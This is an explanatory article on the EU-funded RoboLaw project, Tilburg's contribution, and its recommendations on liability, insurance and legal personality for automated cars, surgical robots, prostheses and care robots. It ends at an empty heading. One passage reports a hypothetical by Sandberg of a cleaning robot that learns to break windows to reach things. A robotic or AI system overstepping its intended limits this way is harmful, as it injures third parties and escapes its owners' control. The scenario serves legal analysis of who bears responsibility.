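# TILT and the RoboLaw project on regulating robotics in Europe

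## What was the RoboLaw project, and what did Tilburg contribute?

RoboLaw was an EU-funded research project on whether European law could cope with robots. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers at five universities worked on it from 2012 to 2014. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, led the group. The second-largest partner was the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The project's main product was a set of recommendations to the European Commission, the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" (the Guidelines), which the partners released on 22 September 2014, as Siegel reported in *Robot jurisprudence* (2014).

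The partners began their *Final Report Summary*, available on CORDIS (the Commission's database of EU-funded research), by asking whether existing legal frameworks are adequate and workable now that robots are spreading quickly, and how robotics affects the norms, values and social processes that people hold dear. Researchers and manufacturers had complained that they could not judge their risks and duties until somebody worked out how the law applied to them. The original proposal, also on CORDIS, was narrower. It focused especially on human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities above their normal level, which is why the project also studied brain implants and prostheses.

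Legal scholars had written about intelligent machines since the 1980s, but mostly about software and mostly in outline. RoboLaw's final report presents the project as the first in-depth investigation of the subject. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by members of the project, makes the more modest and more easily checked claim that RoboLaw was the first project wholly about law and robots to receive funding from the Commission's research framework programmes.

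### Dates, money and partners

The project ran from 1 March 2012 to 31 May 2014, according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the EU's project record. This was three months longer than the 24 months planned in RoboLaw's *Project Description*, on the Munich partner's website. Tilburg University's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe* gives a slightly later end date, 30 June 2014, for Tilburg's own participation. Whichever end date is used, the Guidelines came out after the project had formally ended.

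RoboLaw cost €1,908,342 in total, of which the EU paid €1,497,966. The Munich page and the *ROBOLAW* record both give this EU figure, so the €1.4 million in Siegel's extract from *The Economist* is slightly low. Pisa received €659,366 of the EU money (about 44 per cent) and Tilburg €454,600 (about 30 per cent). The University of Reading received €159,600, Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich €143,278 and Humboldt University in Berlin €81,122.

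Erica Palmerini, a scholar of private law at Sant'Anna, coordinated the project. Her university contributed lawyers and roboticists, and handled management, dissemination and the drafting of the recommendations. Reading supplied engineers who had experimented with implants in the human body. Munich coordinated the work on ethics. Humboldt University of Berlin's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe* gives February 2014 as the end of Humboldt's part, which the philosopher Volker Gerhardt led. Humboldt's main contribution was an early report on the philosophical debate over human enhancement. Leenes and colleagues do not include Humboldt in their list of partners.

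The consortium also consulted people outside the universities, through meetings in Reading (June 2013), Munich (October 2013) and Pisa (January 2014), and through online questionnaires sent to robot makers, insurers, trade unions, care associations and others. According to CORDIS, the Munich meeting included insurance and car companies, surgeons who operate with robots, trade unions and "cyborg associations", and the partners used what they heard in their recommendations.

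### Tilburg's share of the work

At the time of the project, TILT had about thirty researchers. Half were lawyers, and the rest came from fields such as philosophy, public administration, psychology and computer science, according to RoboLaw's *Other members of consortium*. Those who worked on RoboLaw included Ronald Leenes, Bert-Jaap Koops, Maurice Schellekens, Federica Lucivero and Anton Vedder. In 2019 TILT merged with another Tilburg centre, TILEC, into a single department of the law school, according to citizenscience.eu's *Tilburg University*.

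Under the plan, Tilburg's lawyers were to map existing and near-future law on robots, including liability, the legal status of robots and robot rights, and to lead the development of a new method for doing so. Tilburg's philosophers were to study how robots might affect ideas such as autonomy, disability, fairness and equality.

Four case studies fed into the Guidelines, and CORDIS lists the partner responsible for each. TILT wrote the one on automated cars, covering both the law and the ethics. Pisa wrote those on prostheses and care robots, and worked with Munich on the one on surgical robots. Tilburg also hosted two workshops, and Lucivero and Vedder edited the book that came out of the first.

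Much of the rest was joint work, chiefly between Tilburg and Pisa. *Robotic technologies and fundamental rights* (Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2013) examined how robots challenge the rights in Europe's constitutional framework. Koops was the only Tilburg author, and the other four came from Pisa. Leenes is the first author of the 2017 paper and Palmerini the second. The Guidelines are the work of the whole consortium. Tilburg was a leading author of RoboLaw's legal groundwork and the sole author of one case study, but the project was not TILT's, and the healthcare recommendations came mainly from Pisa.

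### A method for comparing laws

Before surveying the law, the team set out a method in deliverable D3.2 for finding and analysing the rules that bear on robots in different countries. Applying the method in full would produce an encyclopedia of norms on robotics and a detailed comparison between the countries. The final report does not say who wrote D3.2, so the evidence that Tilburg led it is the division of tasks in the plan.

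Koops worked on the same problem in *A taxonomy for descriptive research in law and technology* (2013), a chapter of about twenty pages in the first volume of the project's book series. Descriptive research here means recording how the law treats a technology, rather than arguing how it should. Lawyers in different countries sort their rules under different headings, so comparing those rules requires a common taxonomy. The volume grew out of a workshop on regulating technological development, and its closing chapter set out lessons for the Guidelines.

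The survey that followed was much smaller than an encyclopedia, covering five themes that cut across legal systems and three test cases. The authors examined each test case under the law of several countries, chosen as far as was feasible from Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Germany, the United States, Japan and China.

### The inventory of existing law

The survey is deliverable D3.1, the 259-page "Inventory of current state of robolaw". *Robolaw D3.1* (Leenes, Olislaegers and colleagues, 2012) has seventeen authors from Tilburg and Pisa. Leenes is listed first, and Palmerini is among the Pisa contributors.

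Their working definition of a robot was something built by people that shows "both physical and mental agency" but is not a living organism. Leenes and colleagues later credited this definition to the American scholars Neil Richards and William Smart, who count a machine as having agency if it merely appears to an observer to have it. The definition fits industrial robots, care robots and self-driving vehicles. It does not fit everything in the inventory, which also covered "softbots" (autonomous software with no body) and people with robotic prostheses or brain implants, who are living organisms. By October 2014 the project had given up on a single definition. Robohub's *Robolaw why and how to regulate robotics* explains that RoboLaw saw no purpose in one and preferred to examine each kind of machine separately.

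None of the countries in the survey had laws specifically about robots, so the authors asked how general law would apply, theme by theme. CORDIS gives a long summary of their answers.

**Health, safety, consumer and environmental rules.** The EU already had extensive rules to protect factory workers from machinery, and industrial robots had their own technical standard, ISO 10218. These rules depend on a controlled space and a trained operator. A robot in a home, shop or street has neither, and its safety depends as much on how people behave around it as on whether it works properly. The authors concluded that new regulation would be needed for robots outside factories. They also found that one robot may fall under many sets of rules over its life, including those on hazardous substances and electronic waste, and others if it counts as a toy or a car. They left for further study whether these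 rules conflict or leave gaps.

**Liability.** A robot cannot itself be liable for damage, but its maker, owner or user can be, on several grounds. Under fault liability, people must pay for harm they cause by acting carelessly or wrongly. For example, a warehouse manager who knowingly runs a robot with a broken sensor owes damages to the worker it hits. Under strict liability, people must pay whether or not they were at fault. If the law classes a heavy patrol robot as a dangerous object, its owner must pay for a leg it breaks, even after servicing it perfectly. Under product liability, which the EU first harmonised in Directive 85/374/EEC, producers must pay for harm caused by defective products. If a child is injured because a robot lawnmower's blades keep turning when the child lifts it, the maker must pay even though nobody in the factory was careless.

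The inventory considers strict liability, including product liability, more important for robots than fault. Fault depends on whether a person could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did, which is hard to show when nobody directly controls the machine. Even the cause of an accident may be unclear, because hardware, self-learning software, sensors and an unpredictable environment can all contribute. Companies then struggle to estimate their risks, and the inventory suggests that legislatures might have to step in. Heavy liability may make robots safer and more acceptable to the public, but it may also deter manufacturers and users. Light liability encourages experiment but leaves people who get hurt worse off. The inventory asks only for a careful balance, and TILT's study of automated cars later examined the problem in detail.

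The authors found **intellectual property** the least troublesome theme. Patents, trademarks and copyright protect robots much as they protect other inventions and products, and the authors found no obvious difficulty there in a first scan. It was less clear whether copyright could protect works made by a robot. The United Kingdom had legislation that allowed copyright in computer-generated works, while other countries had none and seemed to deny protection. Nobody had settled what counts as a computer-generated work, who first owns the rights in it, or how a machine's output could meet the usual test of an author's "own intellectual creation".

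**Privacy and data protection.** A robot with cameras or microphones will often process data about people, and its owner will often be the data controller, the person legally responsible for that processing. The authors expected that most owners could comply with data protection law without much difficulty, particularly if designers built in the requirements from the start, for instance by encrypting data or asking for consent on a screen. They were less confident about small, highly autonomous devices scattered through everyday surroundings. It may be unclear for whom such a device collects data and why, and without a screen there are few ways to inform people. Manufacturers who sell worldwide face a further problem, because EU data protection law differs a good deal from the law elsewhere.

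**Capacity for legal transactions.** The last theme was whether a robot could make a contract. The example was a care robot that buys food, medicines or bus tickets for the person it looks after. It might be useful for such a robot to have legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, as people and companies do. The robot would then be the buyer of the groceries and would itself owe the shop the money.

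No jurisdiction in the survey gave robots legal personality. The law treated them as "mere tools" and attributed their acts to the humans behind them. The authors saw nothing in principle to prevent a change, since the law decides who or what has legal capacity and had long ago given it to companies. They used the company as their model and asked what a robot would need to match it.

A company must be on a register, and a legislature could fairly easily extend registration to robots, provided it also settled how a robot proves its registered identity. A company also has property, which is harder to arrange for a robot, though the authors thought lawyers could devise a legal construction for it. Property matters because a debtor that owns nothing cannot pay for groceries or compensate someone for an injury. A robot that can owe money can also end up in a lawsuit, and somebody would have to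 represent it in court.

If a legislature solved all this, the authors expected the remaining problems to be smaller. A programmer can make a robot state clearly that it intends to enter into a contract. But contract law also requires the parties to behave reasonably and fairly, and earlier research on artificial intelligence and law had shown that such vague standards translate badly into code. The authors left open whether robots would ever meet them. They argued about what legal personality would require, but did not recommend that any legislature grant it.

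### The two Tilburg workshops

Tilburg's work on the second research question, about values, centred on two meetings. The first, on 15 and 16 November 2012, dealt with human enhancement and led to the book *Beyond Therapy v. Enhancement* (Lucivero and Vedder, 2013). Koops wrote a chapter on framing and metaphor in the argument over therapy and enhancement, and Vedder wrote one on the general distinctions people draw in the ethical debate. Most of the other chapters came from outside Tilburg, on subjects ranging from deep brain stimulation to paternalism in the law.

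The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, argued in the book that technology has always changed how humans are vulnerable. A house protects people from storms, but it can burn down. He thought that both enthusiasts for enhancement and their opponents overlook this and treat vulnerability as something technology has so far left untouched, which enthusiasts want to abolish and opponents want to accept. He argued that enhanced humans would be vulnerable in different ways, and that the useful question is which vulnerabilities we want.

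The second workshop, "Opportunities and risks of robotics in relation to human values", took place on 23 and 24 April 2013 and produced a collection of papers, deliverable D3.3. According to CORDIS, one topic was whether roboticists are responsible for building public trust in robots. Another was how far bodily integrity should limit what people may do with their own bodies. Other topics were how big data in medical diagnosis affects patients' dignity and self-determination, and robots as creators of original works, the copyright question that the inventory had left open.

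## What did the 2014 Guidelines on Regulating Robotics recommend?

The Guidelines recommended different rules for each of the four kinds of machine the partners studied, rather than a general law on robots. For automated cars they mainly recommended compulsory insurance, and for surgical robots, certified training. For robotic prostheses they recommended a compensation fund to replace the maker's liability. For care robots they suggested several measures, including a limited form of legal personality.

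### Why there was no single law for robots

According to CORDIS, the partners thought that robotics, and the areas of law it affects, were too varied for a single solution. Some machines might need new and very specific rules, but lawmakers could adapt existing rules for many others.

Andrea Bertolini, a private-law specialist at Sant'Anna, argued against a single law for all robots in a paper he wrote with Palmerini for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, published in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). Autonomy alone is a poor guide to which machines need new rules. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car can both run unattended, but only the car is likely to change road safety or the layout of cities. Two machines that raise the same legal question may also need different answers. A car and a robotic arm can both malfunction and injure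 somebody, but there are enough car owners to share the cost through insurance and too few users of robotic arms to do the same.

Bertolini also rejected the opposite view, that existing law is always enough. On Robohub, he agreed that the law already covers every new machine. If somebody invented a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller never came back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule, but that rule might have bad effects. Bertolini thought product liability would work reasonably well for some robots and discourage companies from developing others, such as driverless cars and prostheses. He argued that people who dislike robots would often do better to oppose new legislation than to ask for it.

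The partners chose the four cases for their novelty, their likely effect on society and the expertise of the consortium's engineers. They left out drones and military robots. Each study began with engineers explaining how the technology worked, followed by ethical and legal analysis and recommendations. Bertolini believed the method would work for any robot. But it requires a new study for each one, so it gives lawmakers little immediate help with a machine nobody has examined.

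### How product liability could delay automated cars

TILT's study of automated cars began with ethics, concluding that a society may sometimes put privacy, equality, freedom or the pleasure of driving before safety. The legal part, by Maurice Schellekens, was only about safety. He asked whether product liability might hold back cars that would make the roads safer, and published his argument separately in *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (Schellekens, 2015). A chilling effect occurs when makers delay or abandon a useful technology because they fear liability they cannot estimate.

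When a person drives, the person is usually to blame for a crash. When the car drives itself, the user has often done nothing wrong, so the victim is more likely to pursue the manufacturer. Under Directive 85/374/EEC, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". Nobody yet knew what that meant for a car without a driver. Schellekens compared such a car with one driven by a human and found two possible standards:

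- **The statistical standard:** automated cars must cause fewer and less severe accidents overall than human drivers do.
- **The best-driver standard:** an automated car must avoid every accident that the best human driver would have avoided.

Society benefits as soon as the cars meet the statistical standard, but the manufacturer may still be liable. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and automated cars would kill 80, so that switching would save 20 lives. Automated cars fail in different ways from people, for instance when a sensor misreads a scene that any driver would understand. If 30 of the 80 deaths are of this kind, the manufacturer faces 30 cases in which a good driver would have prevented the death.

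Schellekens expected courts to find the statistical standard hard to apply, because only large-scale use can show whether a car meets it. A judge with one accident to decide might instead ask whether a good driver would have avoided it. Manufacturers could not easily lower expectations, because their advertising would raise them and the Dutch Supreme Court had held in 2004 that a warning is an adequate precaution only if people can be expected to act on it. Schellekens concluded that manufacturers would wait until their cars were close to the best-driver standard, and that people would meanwhile die in accidents that automated cars could have prevented.

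Schellekens included fear of bad publicity in his definition of the chilling effect. This weakens his proposed remedy, because insurance can compensate victims but cannot prevent press coverage of a crash.

### Why he turned to insurance

Schellekens wanted manufacturers to remain liable. Certification authorities could not yet specify how safe an automated car had to be, so liability was still an important check on companies that sold dangerous ones. He proposed that an insurer should pay the victim promptly and then decide whether to seek recourse, which means recovering the money from the manufacturer.

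He expected insurers to use recourse selectively. Insurers pay out less when there are fewer accidents, so they have a reason to pursue makers of dangerous cars and leave alone careful makers that had bad luck. He admitted that some insurers might instead sue whenever they saw a chance of recovering money, and that in a market with little competition, insurers might even gain from more accidents because they could raise premiums to match.

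This argument has another problem. An insurer that decides not to sue a careful manufacturer bears the full cost of that decision, but all insurers share the benefit of safer cars. Each insurer therefore has a reason to sue and hope that the others don't.

Most European countries already required motor insurance, but attached it to different kinds of liability. Some made the driver liable, which makes less sense as cars take over the driving. Germany also made the vehicle's holder liable, whoever or whatever was driving, and required the holder to carry third-party insurance, which pays the people whom the insured harms. Schellekens thought countries could easily extend this insurance to automated cars, but he saw two gaps. The rules differed between countries (the Dutch version protected pedestrians and cyclists but not people in another car), and the holder's policy did not pay for the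 holder's own injuries.

Sweden instead used first-party insurance, which pays for the insured side's own injuries, whoever caused them, so nobody had to establish liability first. People in a vehicle claimed on that vehicle's policy, and a pedestrian or cyclist claimed on the policy of the vehicle involved.

### One accident under both systems

Suppose Anna is riding in her automated car when a software fault steers it into a car Ben is driving. Ben's injuries cost €60,000 and Anna's cost €40,000.

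Under a third-party insurance system like Germany's, Ben claims €60,000 from Anna's insurer. Anna's liability policy doesn't cover her own injuries, so unless she has bought extra cover, she has to sue the manufacturer for her €40,000 and prove that the car was defective. Her insurer may also ask the manufacturer to repay the €60,000, so the manufacturer could face two claims totalling €100,000.

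Under **first-party insurance** like Sweden's, Ben's insurer pays Ben €60,000 and Anna's insurer pays Anna €40,000. Neither has to prove fault or a defect. Ben's insurer may then recover its €60,000 from Anna's insurer, because her car caused the crash. Anna's insurer would then bear the full €100,000, which it may claim from the manufacturer if the law allows recourse.

The manufacturer could lose €100,000 under either system. With first-party insurance, the claim would come from an insurer that can compare this crash with many others, and Anna would be paid without having to sue anyone. Swedish victims could still sue the person responsible, but they hardly ever did because claiming on the insurance was much easier.

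Schellekens thought other countries should seriously consider the Swedish system. It covers more victims, and less of the money goes on working out who was to blame. It also removes some of the pressure on drivers to be careful, but this matters less when the car drives itself.

His main worry was cost. Sweden's social insurance paid much of the cost of accidents and could not reclaim it from motor insurers. In a country with less generous social insurance, motor premiums would have to cover more. If only automated cars had to carry this insurance, their owners might pay higher premiums than other drivers, even though their cars were supposed to be safer.

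Bertolini and Palmerini doubted that insurance would help manufacturers much if insurers kept their right of recourse. In their paper for Parliament, they argued that the chilling effect would largely remain because the insurer would sue the manufacturer in the victim's place. They suggested that lawmakers could exempt a manufacturer from liability if its car met detailed technical standards set by an independent body. This would remove the risk that worried Schellekens, but also the check he wanted to keep. The exemption depends on standards good enough to replace liability, and Schellekens did not think the authorities were close to writing them.

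### Is there good evidence of a chilling effect?

The TILT study considered a chilling effect "a distinct possibility", in the words of CORDIS, but did not measure one. Schellekens pointed out that manufacturers were selling only very limited self-driving functions, and he attributed this to caution about liability. But he also described sensors that responded too slowly and software that struggled with anything missing from its maps. Those problems alone could have kept the cars off the market. He acknowledged in a footnote that other scholars did not see a large risk of a chilling effect in Europe.

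For empirical support, project members Leenes and colleagues cited "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability", by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, for the finding that nobody had measured any effect of American product liability on product safety. On this view, companies make safe products mainly to protect their reputations, so reducing their liability would make products little less safe. Schellekens was less convinced by the article. He thought the argument worked only where safety regulation was strong, and for automated cars it was not.

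The other American example was general aviation, meaning small private aircraft. Aircraft makers faced lawsuits over planes that had been flying for more than twenty years. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent over the years 1981 to 2000. The RoboLaw papers did not use this study, although it supports Schellekens's argument well as an example of heavy liability keeping newer machines off the market and making people less safe.

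The project relied on evidence from the US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended manufacturers' product liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok used this age limit in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) to study how owners and pilots behaved when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident.

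Bertolini and Palmerini took this as evidence that a liability exemption need not make products more dangerous. They also described the act as covering commercial aircraft, when it covered small and mostly private ones. The larger problem is that the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case because this let them isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. Their result shows that people who fly old planes take more care when they cannot sue, but not whether a manufacturer would design a new car as carefully without liability. A passenger in a self-driving car also has far less control over safety than a pilot.

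Volvo's behaviour counts against the chilling effect, because manufacturers would be unlikely to volunteer for liability if they feared it as much as the theory implies. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Other car makers followed, according to Leenes and colleagues. Two years before Volvo's promise, Schellekens heard a representative of a major car manufacturer tell RoboLaw's meeting in Munich that the company would assume complete liability when necessary.

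But a company risks little by making such a promise before the cars are on sale, and it can wait to sell them until it is confident that they will rarely crash. Leenes and colleagues thought that strict liability might be manageable once a technology is mature but still discourage companies from developing it that far. This is plausible, but neither the aviation studies nor Volvo's promise tests it, and there was no direct evidence of a chilling effect on automated cars.

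### Surgical robots: certified training

The study of surgical robots centred on the da Vinci system, which a surgeon operates from a console. EU law required checks on the safety of the machine but not on the skill of the surgeon. Any doctor whose hospital had the system could use it without special training. In the United States, patients had sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, and accused it of training surgeons badly.

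The partners recommended a European certificate for surgeons who operate with robots. Candidates would attend lectures, practise on a simulator, take part in real operations and pass a final examination. They would then take further courses to keep the certificate valid. Surgeons interviewed for the project supported such a requirement. The certificate would make it easier for surgeons to work in other member states.

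Two further proposals dealt with lawsuits. A patient who sues a surgeon must show negligence, but one who sues the robot's maker need only show that a defect caused the harm. The partners feared that patients would therefore blame the robot for surgeons' mistakes. They suggested that patients should sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a machine failure, and that only the hospital should be able to sue the maker. They also wanted patients to get the robot's recording of the operation on request, since it could show whether the surgeon or the machine had gone wrong.

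### Robotic prostheses: a fund instead of liability

A robotic hand goes everywhere with its wearer, so its maker cannot predict how much damage a fault will cause. If the hand suddenly opens, the wearer may drop a glass or lose control of a car, and the damage may be €5 or €5 million. Few people need such a hand, so insurers have little data and few customers among whom to spread the cost. A company may therefore decide never to develop the product.

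For prostheses, the partners proposed to separate safety from compensation. Independent experts would set detailed technical standards, and makers whose products met them would be exempt from claims for damages. A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring them to prove a defect. Makers would contribute through a tax or a share of the sale price, and governments could add a subsidy. Bertolini and Palmerini found support for this special treatment in the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to promote assistive technologies.

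The Guidelines acknowledged that no-fault funds usually pay less than courts award, and that critics expect people to take less care when a fund pays for accidents. Under the proposal, wearers would get quick and certain payment but give up the right to sue for a larger sum.

### Care robots: dignity, safety and liability

Care robots help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as washing, eating and remembering medicines. The partners worried that these robots might isolate people by replacing human company. In *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, an Italian summary of the document, Marini and Aprea (2015) explain that users might also lose control over their own lives and that others might treat them as objects. The Guidelines called for firm legal protection of users' fundamental rights, and for privacy rules that also cover relatives who communicate through the robot. In Marini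 and Aprea's account, these proposals are much less specific than the ones on liability.

Care robots raised nearly the opposite liability problem from cars. Directive 85/374/EEC lets a producer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. A care robot may do so many different things in so many homes that its maker could often use this defence. An elderly user would also struggle to prove what had gone wrong. The partners therefore suggested that each robot carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to store the commands it received and what it did.

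The Guidelines also raised the possibility of legal personality for some care robots. The robot would have its own money, perhaps from fees for its services, and would pay for damage out of it. The partners again took the company as their model, this time to limit how much the people behind the robot could lose. The idea did not depend on whether the robot was conscious. Bertolini and Palmerini added that insurance could achieve some of the same results without the difficulties over property and representation that the inventory had listed. For frail users who could not afford insurance, they thought a no-fault scheme might be suitable.

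### The new Product Liability Directive

The law that Schellekens studied has since changed. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces Directive 85/374/EEC for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to products on the market before then.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer's responsibility also lasts longer. If the manufacturer still controls a car's software after the sale, it can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the car safe.

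The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

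In the accident described above, Anna would have a much better chance of recovering her €40,000 from the manufacturer. Her insurer would benefit too, because the directive lets those who take over a victim's rights bring claims. This increases the pressure on manufacturers and makes the recourse that worried Bertolini and Palmerini more effective. Under the directive, member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products. They also cannot use national law to exempt producers from liability under the directive, so the fund that the partners proposed for prostheses could no longer replace that liability without a change in EU law.

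Manufacturers gain some certainty, since they no longer have to guess whether software counts as a product. They also keep the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, although member states may remove it in some circumstances. But the basic test is still the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not specify whether a court should compare an automated car with human drivers in general or with the best of them, and this uncertainty was central to Schellekens's argument.

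## How does the 2017 paper say regulators should deal with robotics?

The Guidelines dealt with four kinds of machine, while in *Regulatory challenges of robotics* Leenes and colleagues asked how regulators should approach robotics in general. The paper appeared online on 23 March 2017, five weeks after the European Parliament adopted its resolution on robotics. Leenes and colleagues want regulators to combine laws, market incentives, social norms and technical design, to use Europe's fundamental rights as a guide, and to revise the rules often. They describe a dilemma for each means of regulation and acknowledge a weakness in each remedy.

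### A definition that includes traffic lights

The authors classify robots along five dimensions:

- **Nature:** what the robot is made of, and whether it has a body at all.
- **Autonomy:** how far it works without human control.
- **Task:** what it does.
- **Operative environment:** where people use it.
- **Human-robot interaction:** how it relates to the people around it.

The da Vinci surgical robot, for example, is a physical machine with almost no autonomy that operates on patients in hospitals under a surgeon's control. The dimensions help sort robots but do not distinguish them from other things, so the authors looked for a defining feature. They rejected autonomy because surgical robots lack it, a physical body because softbots have none, and human likeness because industrial robots don't look like people.

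In the 2017 paper, the defining feature of a robot is programmability, meaning that it can execute a program to carry out a task. By this test, a traffic light is a robot and differs from a driverless car only in complexity. The da Vinci surgical system, unlike a scalpel, is also a robot because software processes the surgeon's movements.

This definition is too broad to be much use in a statute. If a parliament required every robot owner to buy insurance, owners of washing machines would have to buy it too. The definition also fits badly with the paper's introduction, where the authors write that some level of autonomy unites robots and makes them a matter for regulators. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues for a clear legal definition to increase legal certainty, and limits the term to movable machines that work automatically or with some autonomy. That excludes traffic lights, but also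 softbots.

The broad definition does little harm to the rest of the paper, because none of the recommendations depends on it. Like the Guidelines, Leenes and colleagues recommend rules for particular uses, but they don't say how narrow those uses should be, for instance whether a regulator should write rules for "service robots" or only for "personal care robots".

### Four means of regulation

The 2017 paper defines regulation as a deliberate attempt to influence how people behave. It therefore applies to the people who design, build and use robots, at least until robots can hold legal duties themselves. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig identified four means of regulation: law, the market, social norms and "code", which includes any technical design that controls behaviour. A government that wants people to drive more slowly can set a speed limit, tax fast cars, run a campaign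 that makes speeding shameful, or require a device that stops cars from going too fast.

The authors pair each of the four means with one dilemma to organise the discussion, but they acknowledge that any of the dilemmas can arise with other means too.

### Law: lasting rules or clear ones

Lawmakers have to choose between technology-neutral rules, which last longer, and specific rules, which give more legal certainty. For example, a rule that protects the secrecy of the post is clear but does not cover email, while one that protects the secrecy of communication covers letters, faxes, emails and tweets but leaves more doubt about what counts as communication. Lawmakers also have to choose when to act, since early legislation may hinder a new technology, but so may a lack of reliable rules.

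Leenes and colleagues are sceptical of the common complaint that law lags behind technology. They argue that people often make it without checking the law, and that civil liability has coped with many inventions. RoboLaw had faced a similar criticism. Bertolini's *Robots as Products* (2013) reports that Aneta Podsiadla, in a conference paper, cited the project as a risky move towards new rules and proposed assessing the existing ones first. Bertolini replied that RoboLaw had begun with that assessment.

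A neutral rule can overlook the skill that a particular technology requires, as happened with surgical robots. The 1993 EU directive covered them along with scissors and scalpels, and it did not regulate surgeons' skill. Yet a surgeon who uses a robot has to interpret three-dimensional images and control instruments with seven degrees of freedom. Fear of malpractice claims might lead hospitals to train their surgeons anyway, but the authors thought a requirement set in advance might be better, because patients can die from bad surgery.

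Prostheses are harder to regulate because they make the law's basic distinctions doubtful. Policy often permits therapy and restricts enhancement. A doctor may prescribe Ritalin to a child with attention deficit disorder, but many people think a student who takes it before an exam is cheating, though hardly anybody objects to coffee. A robotic arm can replace a missing limb and also be stronger than the original, so it can be both therapy and enhancement.

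The authors draw on Koops's earlier chapter on metaphor to explain why this argument is so hard to settle. People who describe therapy and enhancement as neighbouring territories look for a border between them. Those who see a slippery slope want to stop at the top, and those who call enhancement a lifestyle choice see little need for regulation. The authors suggest instead using Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A regulator would then ask whether the arm gives its wearer more real freedom, regardless of how strong the arm is.

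The line between persons and things is also becoming hard to draw. Neil Harbisson, who cannot see colours, has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds, including some that no human eye can see. If the antenna is a thing, a shop could ask him to remove it and the police could search it like a phone. He has much stronger protection if it is part of his body. The authors favour treating such devices as part of the body, with exceptions for safety. More neutral wording would not have settled this question, and they conclude that lawmakers must first ask what they want to achieve by protecting the body.

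### Market: does autonomy or social value justify new liability rules?

In the market, regulators have to encourage innovation while protecting people from its risks. The paper's main example is liability, particularly the chilling effect that Schellekens had described for automated cars. It also argues that if one country's rules are so strict that its companies give up on a machine, companies elsewhere may develop it to foreign standards and later sell it in that country. The strict country then has less influence over the design than if it had let its industry grow.

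The authors' central claim is that the rules should change because of the social desirability of robots, "not the autonomous nature of robotic applications". Judging desirability requires a deliberate policy decision, so governments may choose which technologies to favour. The authors do not accept lower safety in return, since strict technical standards could replace the pressure of lawsuits.

The claim extends Bertolini's earlier point about vacuum cleaners and driverless cars. It is also consistent with the Guidelines, which proposed one of their largest changes for prostheses, which have little autonomy. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017) similarly rejects an "ontological approach" to robots in favour of a functional one.

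Using autonomy to measure liability can also lead to strange results. Parliament's draft report proposed that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsibility other parties should bear. In *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), a response to the draft, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg imagined a cleaning robot that discovers on its own that it can break windows to reach things. Under the proposed rule, its maker and owner might both escape responsibility, and a neighbour whose window it broke would have to rely on the insurance and compensation fund that the draft also proposed.

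But autonomy matters more than the authors allow. If two cars are equally useful to society but only one is driverless, only the driverless car moves the blame for crashes from drivers to the manufacturer, which is where Schellekens's argument starts. Social desirability cannot explain why that car needs new rules and the other does not. A more convincing explanation is that autonomy, or the unlimited range of uses in the case of prostheses, creates the difficulty, and social desirability is a reason to solve it in the maker's favour.

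Danger is another reason to change liability, often by making it stricter. Henry Prakken, a Dutch specialist in artificial intelligence and law, describes the Dutch rules in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. The owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist must pay unless the owner proves force majeure, meaning an event so exceptional that the driver was in no way to blame. A technical defect does not count, and if the victim is under 14 the courts almost never accept the defence. Although society wanted cars, Dutch law made liability for them stricter because motor vehicles are inherently dangerous and drivers choose to accept the risk.

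These rules burden the owner, and a legislature could still relieve the manufacturer, so they do not refute Leenes and colleagues. But they show that calling a machine desirable doesn't settle who should pay for the harm it causes. People also don't always agree on what is desirable. Leenes and colleagues refer governments to constitutional values, such as the rights of elderly and disabled people in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These values give a fairly clear answer for prostheses. For driverless cars, a government would have to weigh safer roads against privacy, jobs and the pleasure of driving, and the Charter does not rank these.

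### Social norms: follow public opinion or try to change it

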